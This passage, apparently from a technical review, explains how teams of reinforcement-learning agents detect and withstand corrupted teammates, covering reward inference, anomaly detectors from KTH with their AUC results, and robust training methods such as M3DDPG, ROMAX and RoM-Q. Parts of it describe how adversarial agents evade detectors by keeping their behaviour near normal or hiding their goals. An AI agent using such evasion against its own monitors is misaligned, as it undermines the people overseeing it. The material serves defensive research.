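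Wu and colleagues then used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to infer each agent's full reward function. The results for the Medic illustrate the ambiguity. Its true reward gave a weight of 0.63 to evacuating victims and 0.03 to waiting. With the list that included the true rewards, the inferred weights were 0.26 and 0.23. By these weights, the Medic valued waiting almost as much as evacuating victims. Yet an agent that pursued the inferred reward carried out 2.63 evacuations per run, compared with 2.94 for an agent with the true reward. The inferred rewards reproduced the behaviour reasonably well, but they would be poor evidence about motives.

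The results depended heavily on the choice of profiles. When the list left out the true rewards but included partial versions of them, the inferred behaviour was still close to the original. When Wu and colleagues assumed that each agent always believed its teammate had the opposite goals, the inference failed to settle on any reward function. For a defender, a wrong guess about one member can therefore make the estimates for the others wrong, since each member's behaviour can be interpreted only by considering what it expects from its teammates.

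MA-AIRL, a method by Yu and colleagues, estimates each agent's reward without a list of profiles. It trains a set of imitators to behave like the recorded agents, and a discriminator network to tell the recordings from the imitations. The discriminator has one component for the reward and another for the shaping terms, so that shaping distorts the estimated reward less. After training, the reward component is the estimate of each agent's reward.

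In one experiment, an agent tried to reach a target while an adversary tried to work out where it was going and block it. The correlation between the inferred and true rewards was 0.72 for the agent and 0.67 for the adversary, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. The method can therefore recover the goals of two opponents to a useful degree, but it needed 200 recorded episodes of 50 steps each. A StarCraft team with a worst-case adversary among its members would lose 200 battles while collecting that many episodes.

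MA-AIRL also assumes that the agents have settled into an equilibrium, where each responds well, though imperfectly, to what the others do. A team under attack violates this assumption because the adversary has learned to exploit its teammates, while they still act as if it were loyal. MA-AIRL might therefore estimate strange rewards for the loyal teammates too, to account for their failure to adapt.

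In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification*, Rucker, Adams and colleagues (2021) studied something closer to a StarCraft battle. They simulated 36 fights on open ground between a red force of 12 soldiers and a blue force of 11. Red always assaulted, while blue assaulted in 12 fights, tried to outflank red in 13 and fell back in 11. The researchers recorded every soldier's position and health every three seconds and inferred a reward function for blue from each fight.

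They then grouped the matches by the similarity of these reward functions, without using the strategy labels. One group contained 82% of the fallback matches, and another contained 80% of the assault and flanking matches. The remaining seven matches were the ones that began with the two forces very close together, where soldiers often died before a strategy could develop. The grouping separated retreat from attack perfectly in the other 29 matches.

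Rucker and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify the strategy. It was right in 26 of 36 matches (72%) when it used the inferred rewards and in 22 (61%) when it used a direct summary of the soldiers' behaviour. A difference of four matches is weak evidence that inferring rewards is worth the extra effort.

The deserting Stalker's teammates face roughly the same problem of telling retreat from attack. But Rucker and colleagues had complete recordings of matches that lasted about three minutes on average, and they knew where everyone was. An agent in mid-battle has only its own view of the fight so far. The classifier also learned from labelled examples of three known strategies, whereas a new attacker may behave in a way that nobody has labelled.

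### Testing whether an agent has any goal

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) uses an approach from economics to first check whether an agent is maximising anything at all. Suppose a shopper buys two apples on Monday, when two pears would have cost less, and two pears on Tuesday, when two apples would have cost less. The shopper seems to prefer apples on Monday and pears on Tuesday. If the shopper always likes more fruit, no fixed preferences can explain both purchases.

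Afriat's theorem turns this idea into an exact test. Let $\alpha_k$ be the list of prices at time $k$ and $\beta_k$ the list of quantities that the agent chose. The choices are consistent with a fixed goal if and only if some numbers $\phi_k$ and $\lambda_k > 0$ satisfy

$$\phi_s - \phi_k \le \lambda_k\, \alpha_k \cdot (\beta_s - \beta_k)$$

for every pair of times $k$ and $s$. Here $\phi_k$ acts as the agent's satisfaction with its choice at time $k$, and $\lambda_k$ as the value of an extra unit of money at that time. If the choice made at time $s$ is better than the one made at time $k$, it must have been too expensive at time $k$, or the agent would have taken it then. A computer can check all the inequalities with a linear program. When the agent passes, the result is a whole set of possible goals, because the test can establish only the order of the agent's preferences.

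Krishnamurthy sketches how a version for several agents could identify malicious agents in a field of sensors. The "quantities" are each agent's distances from the sensors, and the "price" is the cost of moving away from them. Malicious agents coordinate their positions and try to avoid detection, while harmless agents move at random. A group is suspect if its movements are consistent with a common goal. The example is brief and includes no experiment.

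The loyal members of a cooperative team also have a goal, so the same reasoning would make them suspects. The version for several agents tests whether they act as if they were all trying to increase a single common quantity, as a team with a shared reward does. A designer could instead use the test to look for members whose behaviour fits no goal. This might catch the broken unit that acts at random, which the two-goal test handles badly. Krishnamurthy also gives a version for noisy observations that limits how often the test rejects an agent that has a goal. For a team looking for broken members, this would limit false alarms, but the designer would have to know the distribution of the noise.

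It is hard to see how a StarCraft unit could run such a test during a battle. The observer needs a series of known, changing prices and a measured response to each, and nothing in the game corresponds neatly to a price. A member with a hostile goal would also pass the test, so the observer would still face the ambiguity of inferring which goal it had.

An adversary could also try to hide that it has a goal. Krishnamurthy describes how a radar can change its responses so that they only just pass the test, and cites numerical examples where the radar hides its goal quite well with a small loss in performance. The radar gives up some accuracy to do this, but a saboteur might give up very little, because the erratic behaviour that disguises its goal would also harm the team.

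## The KTH detectors: comparing a teammate's actions with predictions

An agent can also watch for malicious teammates without estimating values or goals, by learning how its teammates normally behave and raising an alarm when one starts behaving differently. Kazari, Shereen and Dán developed such a detector at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, described in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), and extended it to continuous actions in 2025. Both versions closely resemble Lin and colleagues' first proposal, since each agent judges the others from its own observations. But the agent estimates only how likely a teammate's action was, not its value to the team.

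### Predicting the next action

In the experiments, the designers first trained the team in the usual way and froze its policies. The loyal team then played another 20,000 episodes, in which the agents learned to predict their teammates' next actions. The detector was trained after the policies were frozen because a predictor trained on a changing policy would soon be out of date, although the abstract of the 2023 paper places this training "during cooperative learning".

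Each predictor is a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. It takes the agent's own observations so far and gives a probability for each action the teammate could take. It is trained to predict the action the teammate actually took, so training needs no examples of attacks. Each agent has one predictor per teammate, so a team of five needs 20 and a team of ten needs 90.

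During a real episode, the agent turns each prediction into a normality score. If $p_t(a)$ is the predicted probability of action $a$ at step $t$, and the teammate actually takes action $a_t$, the score is

$$z_t = \log\frac{p_t(a_t)}{\max_a p_t(a)}$$

The most likely action always scores 0, and any less likely action scores below 0. Dividing by the highest probability allows for moments when the teammate is hard to predict. If ten actions are equally likely, each scores 0, even though each has only a 10% chance.

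Here is an example with invented probabilities for a Stalker in the middle of a battle:

| Teammate's action | Predicted probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot | 0.60 | 0 |
| Advance | 0.30 | −0.69 |
| Stop | 0.08 | −2.01 |
| Retreat | 0.02 | −3.40 |

If these probabilities stay the same, a loyal Stalker's score will average about −0.44 per step, and the score of one that always retreats will average −3.40. The agent averages the scores over a window of recent steps or the whole episode so far, and raises an alarm when the average falls below a threshold.

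Kazari and colleagues leave the threshold to the designer and report results for a range of values. A designer could run the loyal team in the simulator and choose the highest threshold that keeps false alarms acceptably rare.

Averaging over the whole episode makes late attacks harder to catch. Suppose the threshold is −1.2 and the Stalker behaves loyally for 30 steps before it turns. The agent then raises an alarm only at the eleventh retreat in a row, because the earlier good behaviour keeps the average high. With a window of ten steps, three retreats would be enough. A loyal Stalker also stops or retreats in its first step 10% of the time, which would set off the same alarm. To avoid these false alarms, the designer would have to lower the threshold, which would delay the detection of late attacks even more.

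Short windows have a similar problem with noise. In a StarCraft battle with ten units per side, Kazari and colleagues found that with a short window, keeping false alarms at 1% required a threshold so low that detection became slow.

### Detection rates and delays in 2023

Kazari and colleagues tested the detector on two SMAC maps, 2s3z and the larger MMM, where ten units fight ten. They also used Simple Tag, a particle environment where three agents chase a prey, and a Level-Based Foraging task with five agents and four food items. In each task they corrupted one agent, either by giving it a learned worst-case policy or by falsifying its observations with Lin and colleagues' method. They ran 400 episodes per attack and counted an attack as detected once any other agent raised an alarm.

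Their main measure is the AUC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate as the threshold changes. It is roughly the probability that a randomly chosen attacked episode looks more abnormal than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | AUC, actions controlled | AUC, observations falsified |
|---|---|---|
| SMAC, 2s3z | 1 | 0.999 |
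| SMAC, MMM | 1 | 0.999 |
| Simple Tag | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 0.979 | 0.873 |

The deserting Stalker is therefore very easy to detect with a network trained for the purpose. Agents also detected the StarCraft attacks quickly. On MMM, where an episode can last 150 steps, they detected both attacks in under ten steps on average, with a false alarm rate close to zero. When the attack began at a random point in the first half of the episode, detection took up to about 20 steps.

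Detection took longer in Simple Tag, relative to its 25-step episodes. An agent there has only five actions, and in the first few steps the predictors give all of them similar probabilities, so even a hostile action scores close to 0. A StarCraft unit has more than ten actions, many of them very unlikely in a given situation, so an attacker that picks one of these is easy to detect.

### Continuous actions

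A robot's motor can apply any force within a range, so a predictor cannot list a probability for each action. Dividing the range into intervals would make a list possible, but its length grows exponentially with the number of action dimensions. With three intervals for each of nine dimensions, the predictor needs 3⁹, or 19,683, outputs.

Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list of probabilities with a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution. The recurrent network predicts the mean $\mu_t$ of the teammate's action and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_t$, which describes how much each part of the action varies and how the parts vary together. For nine dimensions this takes only 54 outputs. The score has the same definition as before, with probability densities in place of probabilities, and it simplifies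 to

$$z_t = -\tfrac{1}{2}(a_t-\mu_t)^\top \Sigma_t^{-1}(a_t-\mu_t)$$

When the action is a single number, this is minus half the squared distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. If the predicted mean is 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, an action of 0.2 scores 0 and an action of 0.5, three standard deviations away, scores −4.5.

The advantage of the normal distribution is that the score of a loyal teammate has a known average and spread, whatever the situation. If the action has $d$ dimensions and the prediction is right, the score has mean $m = -d/2$ and standard deviation $\sigma = \sqrt{d/2}$. The agent can therefore use a cumulative sum, as in the shortfall test, with an allowance $w$:

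$$c_t = \max\left(0,\ c_{t-1} + \frac{m - z_t}{\sigma} - w\right)$$

With one dimension and an allowance of 0.05, the action that scores −4.5 raises the sum by about 5.6, and the action that scores 0 lowers it by about 0.8. A second sum, with the sign reversed, rises when scores are too high. A loyal teammate's actions should scatter around the prediction, so a teammate that hits the predicted value every time is also abnormal. The 2023 detector had no such check, so it would never have flagged a unit that always took the most likely action.

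The researchers tested the new detector on four tasks from PettingZoo, a library of multi-agent environments. In Multiwalker, five two-legged robots carry a package. In Tag, three agents hunt a prey. In World Comm, four agents chase a fifth that collects food and can hide in forests, and in Pistonball, ten pistons push a ball to the left. The team played 500 episodes without an attack and 500 under each attack. In the table below, each cell gives the team's average reward, with the detector's AUC in brackets:

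| Task | No attack | Worst-case adversary | Random actions | Small changes to normal actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | −12.7 | −107.6 (0.996) | −75.6 (0.995) | −42.7 (0.674) |
| Tag | 101.8 | 64.9 (0.993) | 68.1 (0.843) | 90.4 (0.653) |
| World Comm | 37.6 | 26.7 (0.995) | 30.4 (0.677) | 34.7 (0.884) |
| Pistonball | 228.6 | 83.1 (0.999) | 202.1 (0.997) | 215.1 (0.581) |

The new detector catches the worst-case adversary almost perfectly in all four tasks. The natural comparison is a version of the 2023 detector with three or more intervals per dimension. The version that Kazari and colleagues tested had lower AUCs against this adversary, between 0.758 in Pistonball and 0.972 in Multiwalker, but it did better than the new detector against random actions and small changes in Tag and World Comm. A small change can push an action into an interval to which the predictor assigns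 a low probability, while the same change is only a minor deviation under the new detector's normal distribution.

Agents detected the most harmful attacks in fewer than five steps at a very low false alarm rate, and immediately in Multiwalker. These delays look shorter than the 2023 ones partly because the researchers calculated them differently. In 2023 they counted the delay for an undetected attack as running to the end of the episode, but in 2025 they averaged only over episodes with a detection. The false alarm rate is also uncertain, because even a detector with no false alarms in 500 normal episodes could have a true rate of about 0.6%.

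The covariance matrix was essential. When Kazari and colleagues assumed that the parts of an action vary independently, the AUC against random actions fell from 0.99 to 0.73 in Multiwalker and from 0.84 to 0.53 in Tag. A loyal agent's actions follow patterns, such as moving two joints together, and random actions break those patterns even when each part looks normal on its own.

Detection also depends heavily on the allowance. In Multiwalker, the AUC against random actions was 0.85 with no allowance, 0.99 with an allowance of 0.5 and 0.55 with an allowance of 1. A defender has to choose the allowance before knowing the attack, so the best figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

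Kazari and colleagues checked whether the normal distribution is realistic by comparing loyal agents' average scores with the theoretical mean. The two matched closely in every task (−2.010 against −2 in Multiwalker, for example). This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because a distribution of any shape gives the same average score if it has the predicted mean and covariance. For example, if a robot passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, a normal distribution fitted to its behaviour peaks in the middle, so driving straight into the obstacle gets the best possible score. Kazari and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation can fail when behaviour has several peaks, and suggest that a centralised detector might then be necessary.

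### Harm against detectability

An attacker who knows about the detector can try to avoid it. Both papers test adversaries that try to lower the team's reward while keeping their scores close to normal, with varying degrees of caution about being detected. In most of the 2023 tasks, the adversaries that were hardest to detect also did the least harm, since they had to act much like the loyal agent they had replaced. A detector can therefore limit the damage even when it never raises an alarm. Kazari and Dán later based a training method, BATPAL, partly on this finding.

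There is a theoretical reason to expect such a trade-off. Dán (2025) explains in *From Pixels to Policies* that, in the textbook version of the detection problem, the average detection delay is inversely proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between normal and hostile behaviour, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. An attacker that wants twice as much time before detection has to halve this divergence. In *Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria*, Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán (2025) define a class of attacks with the best possible trade-off for the attacker. They prove that a generalised cumulative sum test is asymptotically optimal against these attacks, which means roughly that no other test is appreciably faster when false alarms have to be very rare. In a simulated traffic-routing game based on the city of Sioux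 Falls, their test effectively limited the loss an attacker could cause.

But the trade-off doesn't hold in Level-Based Foraging, where Kazari and colleagues found an adversary that did as much harm as the worst-case one, yet the agents detected it only about 20% of the time. They suggest that the agents' observations may have too little in common for one agent to predict another, or that the task may need such precise coordination that a small change in one agent's behaviour ruins it. Some food in this task is too heavy for one agent, so a member that arrives a step late or stands in the wrong square could plausibly do a lot of damage without looking odd.

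The 2025 results also call for caution, because random actions in World Comm lowered the team's score by 7.2 points, about two-thirds of the loss caused by the worst-case adversary. The AUC for detecting them was only 0.677. Kazari and colleagues nevertheless call this harm negligible and conclude that only attacks with little impact can escape detection. In Tag, random actions did almost as much harm as the worst-case adversary, and the AUC was 0.843. A member that has broken down could also act randomly.

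Random actions even outperformed the adversaries that were trying to avoid detection. In Tag, the more cautious of these two adversaries left the team with 69.2 points and had an AUC of 0.968, so random actions were both more harmful and harder to detect. In World Comm, the cautious adversary did about as much harm as random actions but was easier to detect, with an AUC of 0.912 compared with 0.677. It had evidently not learned the best way to avoid detection, so a stronger attacker could probably do more harm than these experiments suggest at the same risk of being caught.

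### Unusual actions and harmful ones

Unlike the shortfall test, the KTH approach doesn't need an accurate critic, which is a great practical advantage. A designer can easily check a predictor against what loyal agents actually do, whereas nobody can directly observe the true value of an action. Equally good actions also cause fewer problems. If a teammate chooses evenly among five of them, a good predictor gives each a probability of 20%, and each scores 0. If loyal teammates sometimes retreat from enemies that the observer cannot see, the predictor can learn how often this happens.

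Predictors also become unreliable in unfamiliar situations, because they were trained only on loyal teams. But an attack usually starts in a familiar situation, and an agent that detects it within ten steps does so before the battle has changed much.

However, the score does not measure harm. In the StarCraft example, a retreat scores −3.40 whether it loses the battle or saves the unit. A loyal teammate looks suspicious if it finds a new and equally good route, or if the designers have improved its policy but not yet retrained the predictors. A harmful action barely affects the score if loyal agents often take the same action for good reasons. An observer with a usable critic could combine the two tests and ignore unusual actions with a small shortfall, though errors in the critic would then matter again.

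As with the shortfall test, an observer may accuse a loyal teammate that is only reacting to the attack. Kazari and colleagues measured false alarms only in episodes without an attack, so neither paper reports how often agents accuse a loyal member during one. The 2025 paper reports that the detector can identify two corrupted members at once, with AUCs of at least 0.98 in Multiwalker and Pistonball.

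These detectors depend on seeing a teammate's actions. The 2025 paper assumes that each agent can always observe or infer the actions of the same set of neighbours, which fails when a Stalker runs beyond its teammates' sight range. Looking for unusual observations instead of unusual actions works poorly. When Kazari and colleagues adapted a detector that does this, its AUC against the worst-case adversary was 0.61 in Multiwalker and 0.55 in Tag, and it could not identify which agent was corrupted.

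### What to do after an alarm

The two detector papers briefly mention that a team could remove or replace a corrupted agent after detecting it, or have the other agents adjust their policies, but they don't test any of these responses.

Removal may be a good option for a warehouse robot or a drone that someone can switch off. It is impossible in StarCraft, and the defeats of Guo and colleagues' ten loyal Marines suggest it might not help much even if it were possible. Replacing an agent requires a spare, and the other agents can adjust their policies only if they have trained for it.

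The right threshold depends on how agents respond to an alarm. If they only move a little closer together, a false alarm does almost no harm and the threshold can be sensitive. A false alarm that leads them to shut the suspect down helps the attacker by depriving the team of a loyal member.

A malicious member could exploit this by accusing a teammate. In the experiments, one alarm from any non-victim agent was enough to count as a detection, but a deployed team doesn't know which of its members are non-victims. If a single accusation leads to removal, the adversary can get its loyal teammates removed one after another. Kazari and colleagues mention requiring several agents to agree, which would stop a lone false accuser but would catch the real adversary only if several loyal agents had a good view of it.

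Some teams can wait until an episode ends to respond. *BARD-MARL* (2026) describes a detector for a network of traffic signals that examines each agent's complete record after a run, gives each agent a suspicion score and returns a list of suspects. An operator could then inspect the suspects' junctions before the next run, but the detector cannot help during the run.

In October 2025, Dán presented early results for a method that combines detection with a response. The method won 36% of the time, against 0% for ordinary MAPPO and 35% for EIR-MAPPO, which trains agents to act on their beliefs about who is malicious. An "oracle", which presumably knows who the adversary is from the start, won 75% of the time. Dán's slides don't describe the task, the attack or the response, so the comparison is hard to interpret. But if the oracle does know who the adversary is, the gap between 36% and 75%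 suggests that a team could gain a lot from identifying the adversary sooner or responding to it better.

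## M3DDPG: training as if all the other agents were hostile

Lin and colleagues suggested treating every agent as a potential adversary in 2020, but an algorithm that does much the same thing already existed. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, introduced M3DDPG, a modified version of MADDPG. When M3DDPG trains an agent, it assumes that all the others have shifted their actions a little in the direction that hurts that agent most. (Shihui Li, who led this work, is a different person from Simin Li, who led the 2023 paper on Byzantine failures.)

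Agents that train together get used to each other's habits, so a policy that does well against its training partners can do badly when an opponent changes strategy. Shihui Li and colleagues wanted policies that would still work in that case, which is a broader aim than defending a team against traitors.

### A pessimistic critic

MADDPG trains a separate critic for each agent. It updates agent $i$'s critic much as Q-learning updates its table, by taking a step from its stored experience and moving the estimate for that step towards a target value:

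$$y = r_i + \gamma\, Q'_i(x', a'_1, \dots, a'_N)$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's reward, $x'$ contains all the agents' next observations, and $a'_j$ is the action that agent $j$'s policy would choose next. $Q'_i$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic, which stops the target from changing too quickly.

M3DDPG uses the worst possible actions of the other agents instead of the ones their policies would choose. If $a'_{-i}$ stands for the next actions of everyone except agent $i$, the target becomes

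$$y = r_i + \gamma \min_{a'_{-i}} Q'_i(x', a'_i, a'_{-i})$$

The actor's update changes in the same way. With $\theta_i$ for the weights of agent $i$'s policy $\mu_i$, and $o_i$ for its observation, the policy now aims for

$$\max_{\theta_i}\ \min_{a_{-i}}\ Q_i(x, a_i, a_{-i}) \quad \text{with } a_i = \mu_i(o_i)$$

The algorithm repeats this for each agent. It treats agents 2 and 3 as hostile when it trains agent 1, and agents 1 and 3 as hostile when it trains agent 2.

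The inner minimum is hard to find because the actions are continuous and the critic is a neural network. Searching for it with many small steps would work better, but the algorithm would have to repeat the search at every update, which takes too long. Shihui Li and colleagues therefore take a single step. They shift each other agent's action by

$$\hat{\varepsilon}_j = -\alpha_j\, \nabla_{a_j} Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_N)$$

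The gradient $\nabla_{a_j} Q_i$ gives the direction in which changing agent $j$'s action raises agent $i$'s value fastest, so the minus sign makes the shift harmful to agent $i$. The step size $\alpha_j$ sets how hostile agent $j$ is assumed to be. The method comes from adversarial training, where designers train a classifier on inputs altered to make it fail. The method works well if the critic is close to linear over the step.

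### The target with and without the shift

Suppose agent 1 has two teammates, each agent's action is a number between −1 and 1, and agent 1's critic gives this value in the next state:

$$Q'_1 = 4 + 2a_1 + 3a_2 - 4a_3$$

The agents' policies output $a_1 = 0.5$, $a_2 = 0.6$ and $a_3 = -0.2$, so the value is 7.6. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, MADDPG's target is $1 + 0.9 \times 7.6 = 7.84$.

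For M3DDPG, the gradient is 3 for agent 2's action and −4 for agent 3's. With a step size of 0.1, agent 2's action falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and agent 3's rises from −0.2 to 0.2. The value is now 5.1, and the target is $1 + 0.9 \times 5.1 = 5.59$.

The reduction of 2.25 accumulates across steps, because each target depends on a critic that earlier pessimistic targets have already lowered. If the teammates' actions mattered this much at every step of a very long episode, the critic's estimate would eventually fall by 22.5. Even a small step size can therefore make an agent very pessimistic.

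In this example, the lower target does not change what agent 1 should do now, because the value rises by 2 for each unit of $a_1$ whatever its teammates do. The shift changes an agent's behaviour only when the value of its action depends on what the others do, as it usually does in a team.

Suppose instead that agent 1 chooses how much effort to put into a joint task, from 0 to 1, and its critic gives the value $2a_1a_2 - a_1^2$. The agent does best by matching its teammate's effort. If the teammate's policy always chooses 0.6, MADDPG will teach agent 1 to choose 0.6 too. M3DDPG will teach it to choose less:

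| Step size | Agent 1's effort | Value if the teammate is loyal | Value if the teammate does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (MADDPG) | 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.27 | −0.09 |

With a step size of 0.1, agent 1 loses very little when its teammate is loyal and is noticeably safer when the teammate isn't. With 0.5, it is much safer but loses a quarter of the value of working with a loyal teammate.

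### Choosing the step size

With a step size of 0, M3DDPG is the same as MADDPG. A larger step makes the policy more robust in principle, but it makes training harder, and the agents may fail to learn a good policy. The linear approximation also becomes less accurate as the step grows. Shihui Li and colleagues tried step sizes of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001.

A fixed step size can make training very unstable, because the size of the gradient changes as the critic learns. Shihui Li and colleagues therefore suggest dividing the gradient by its length, so that the step size alone determines how far each action moves. In the three-agent example, a step size of 0.1 would then move each teammate's action by exactly 0.1, and the target would be 7.21. If training is still unstable, they suggest also multiplying the shift by the size of the teammate's action, so that the shift stays small when the action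 is small.

A designer can set a different step size for each of the other agents. Shihui Li and colleagues say that, ideally, only competitors' actions would need shifting, but they found that also shifting collaborators' actions by a smaller amount could improve the policies further. This is encouraging for using the method against malicious teammates, though they give no figures for the improvement.

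### Tests against opponents

Shihui Li and colleagues tested M3DDPG on four of the particle environments. None of them was fully cooperative, since each had a team on one side and a single opponent on the other:

- In covert communication, Alice sends Bob a message using a secret key, while Eve listens in and tries to reconstruct it.
- In keep-away, two agents try to reach a landmark and push an opponent away from it.
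- In physical deception, two agents know which of two landmarks is the target and try to hide this from an opponent.
- In predator-prey, three slow predators chase one faster prey.

They trained both sides with each algorithm and compared the results on 2,500 fixed starting configurations. In all four environments, the team scored highest when M3DDPG had trained the team and MADDPG its opponent, and lowest when the algorithms were swapped. They present the scores as bar charts scaled from 0 to 1, without giving the numbers.

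They also ran a worst-case test, in which they froze each trained team and trained a new opponent against it. The M3DDPG teams earned a higher reward than the MADDPG teams in all four environments. Lin and colleagues later ran a similar test in StarCraft, but trained a traitor instead of an opponent.

These results are good evidence that M3DDPG can help a team against an unfamiliar opponent, but no team member turned hostile in any of the tests. A traitor does more damage than an opponent because its teammates rely on it and don't expect it to cause trouble. *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics* (2019), which proposes a different improvement to MADDPG, describes M3DDPG's gains as limited to adversarial tasks.

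M3DDPG also never trains agents alongside a traitor. In the simulator, agents take their normal actions with some random noise for exploration, and the hostile shifts are used only in the training calculations. The stored experience therefore contains no battles in which a Stalker deserted, and the critic must extrapolate to estimate what happens after a large departure from normal play. The policies also use only the current observation, so an agent cannot build up evidence about a teammate over time and is equally cautious with loyal and hostile ones.

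### ROMAX: a bound on the worst case

The single gradient step may miss the worst actions. Shihui Li and colleagues acknowledge that it finds only a locally bad case, and that agents may still do badly against opponents with drastically different strategies. In *ROMAX*, Sun, Kim and How (2021) explain why this weakens the method. Suppose the gradient step finds actions that lower the critic's value to 5, but other permitted actions would lower it to 3. Training could raise the 5 to 6 and leave the 3 unchanged, so the policy would look more robust but be no safer in the worst case.

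ROMAX instead calculates a number that is guaranteed to be no higher than the critic's true minimum, as long as every other agent's action stays within a chosen distance $\epsilon$ of normal. It does this with a convex relaxation, which replaces a difficult problem with an easier one that allows some extra possibilities. The critic consists of units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If a unit's input $z$ always lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive, the relaxation allows any output $h$ that satisfies

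$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}$$

For example, if the input can range from −1 to 3 and is currently 1, the true output is 1, but the relaxation allows anything from 1 to 1.5. All the constraints are now linear, so a computer can find the lowest value efficiently. This value may be lower than any the real critic could produce, because the relaxation includes outputs that the units cannot give. In practice, Sun and colleagues use existing software that calculates such bounds quickly.

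If $\bar{Q}_i$ is this lower bound, ROMAX trains each policy to maximise a weighted average:

$$(1-\kappa_i)\,Q_i + \kappa_i\,\bar{Q}_i$$

The weight $\kappa_i$ lies between 0 and 1. Sun and colleagues keep some weight on the ordinary value because the bound can be much too pessimistic early in training. ROMAX removes the step size, which they say is hard to tune, but the designer still has to choose $\epsilon$ and $\kappa_i$.

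Sun and colleagues call the resulting robustness certified. The certificate covers the critic's estimate, though, so it guarantees little about the actual reward if the critic is wrong. It also doesn't cover an agent whose action differs from its normal one by more than $\epsilon$.

They compared the three algorithms on predator-prey and physical deception, with 250 episodes for each pairing. Each score below is the sum of the average rewards per step against opponents from all three algorithms, and higher is better:

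| Task and role | MADDPG | M3DDPG | ROMAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey: three predators | 0.174 | 0.514 | 1.12 |
| Predator-prey: prey | −2.361 | −2.047 | −1.173 |
| Physical deception: opponent | −2.298 | −2.400 | −1.697 |
| Physical deception: team of two | 0.835 | 0.848 | 0.892 |

ROMAX had the best score in every role, and each training iteration took only about 8% longer than with MADDPG. In predator-prey, its advantage is large for both sides. In physical deception, almost all of its advantage is in the lone opponent's role. The teams of two differ by well within the margin of error, as M3DDPG's score of 0.848 has a standard error of 0.139.

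The table also casts some doubt on the original M3DDPG results. When Sun and colleagues added the scores for both roles in physical deception, M3DDPG did slightly worse than MADDPG (−1.552 compared with −1.463). Against an opponent trained with MADDPG, the M3DDPG team earned 0.248 per step and the MADDPG team 0.482. Shihui Li and colleagues had found the M3DDPG team ahead. Sun and colleagues suspect that a step size tuned for one task may not suit another.

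They also froze the prey's policy and trained new predators to exploit it. The ROMAX prey was the hardest to exploit, and the M3DDPG and MADDPG prey differed little. They ran this test with only three random seeds, and again no team contained a traitor.

### Too much caution, or too little

Simin Li and colleagues object that an adversary is unlikely to control every agent, so policies trained for that case can become too conservative. Wang and Wu (2019), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies*, had already called the assumption too pessimistic for cooperative tasks and for tasks that mix cooperation and competition. They proposed training several policies for each agent to suit different known scenarios, along with a predictor that chooses between them during an episode. They report that this outperformed M3DDPG in every environment they tested.

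The objection is convincing when failures are independent. If each of four teammates has a 1% chance of being compromised, all four will be compromised about once in 100 million episodes, which is too rare to justify giving up much cooperation. The objection is less convincing if all the agents run the same software, because one security flaw could then expose them all.

A designer can respond by making the shifts small. Each agent then prepares for teammates that are all slightly unhelpful rather than completely hostile, which may reduce performance only slightly in normal play. Simin Li and colleagues describe M3DDPG as using a small perturbation budget.

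But training against small shifts doesn't prepare an agent for a single teammate that abandons its policy. In the three-agent example, the shifts lowered the value from 7.6 to 5.1. An attacker with full control of agent 2 could set its action to −1, which would lower the value to 2.8 even if agent 3 stayed loyal. Full control of agent 3 would do the same harm. M3DDPG therefore assumes too many hostile teammates, each deviating too little from its policy.

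It may not be possible to make the shifts large enough to cover a full takeover. When Simin Li and colleagues used M3DDPG as a baseline, they found that large shifts stopped it from converging in fully cooperative tasks. They chose the largest setting that still allowed full cooperation, which was 0.1 in a simple matrix game and in Level-Based Foraging, and 0.01 in StarCraft. *SAJA* (2025), which describes a framework for attacking multi-agent systems, includes a version of M3DDPG with a single shared critic and a setting of 0.001.

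StarCraft poses another difficulty because its actions are discrete, so a unit cannot shoot slightly less. Simin Li and colleagues dealt with this by shifting the action probabilities before passing them to the critic. If a loyal Stalker shoots with 90% probability and retreats with 10%, a shift of 0.01 might change these to 89% and 11%. The Stalker that deserted in Lin and colleagues' experiment deviated much further from normal behavior.

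The later algorithms RoM-Q and ARNEQ instead assume that only a few agents are hostile, but that those few can do anything.

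## RoM-Q and ARNEQ: preparing for any few agents to be corrupted

In a power grid or a communication network, one overloaded component can make others fail, and some components matter much more than others, so an attacker who can take over only one or two will choose them carefully. *Robust Multi-agent Q-learning in Cooperative Games with Adversaries* (Nisioti, Bloembergen and Kaisers, 2021) describes a training algorithm for this situation, RoM-Q (robust multi-agent Q-learning). It assumes that an attacker controls exactly $K$ of the team's $N$ agents, picks the $K$ whose corruption will hurt the team most, and can make them take any action.

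RoM-Q uses its table of joint action values to calculate how much an attack would hurt the team, and lowers its estimates accordingly. As with M3DDPG, nobody attacks the team during training.

### One linear program for each possible set of adversaries

RoM-Q builds on minimax-Q, an algorithm that Littman published in 1994 for two players with opposite rewards. A minimax-Q player keeps a value for every combination of its own action $a$ and its opponent's action $b$. Q-learning would use the highest value in the next state, but minimax-Q uses the highest average value that the player can guarantee:

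$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{b}\ \sum_a \pi(a)\, Q(s,a,b)$$

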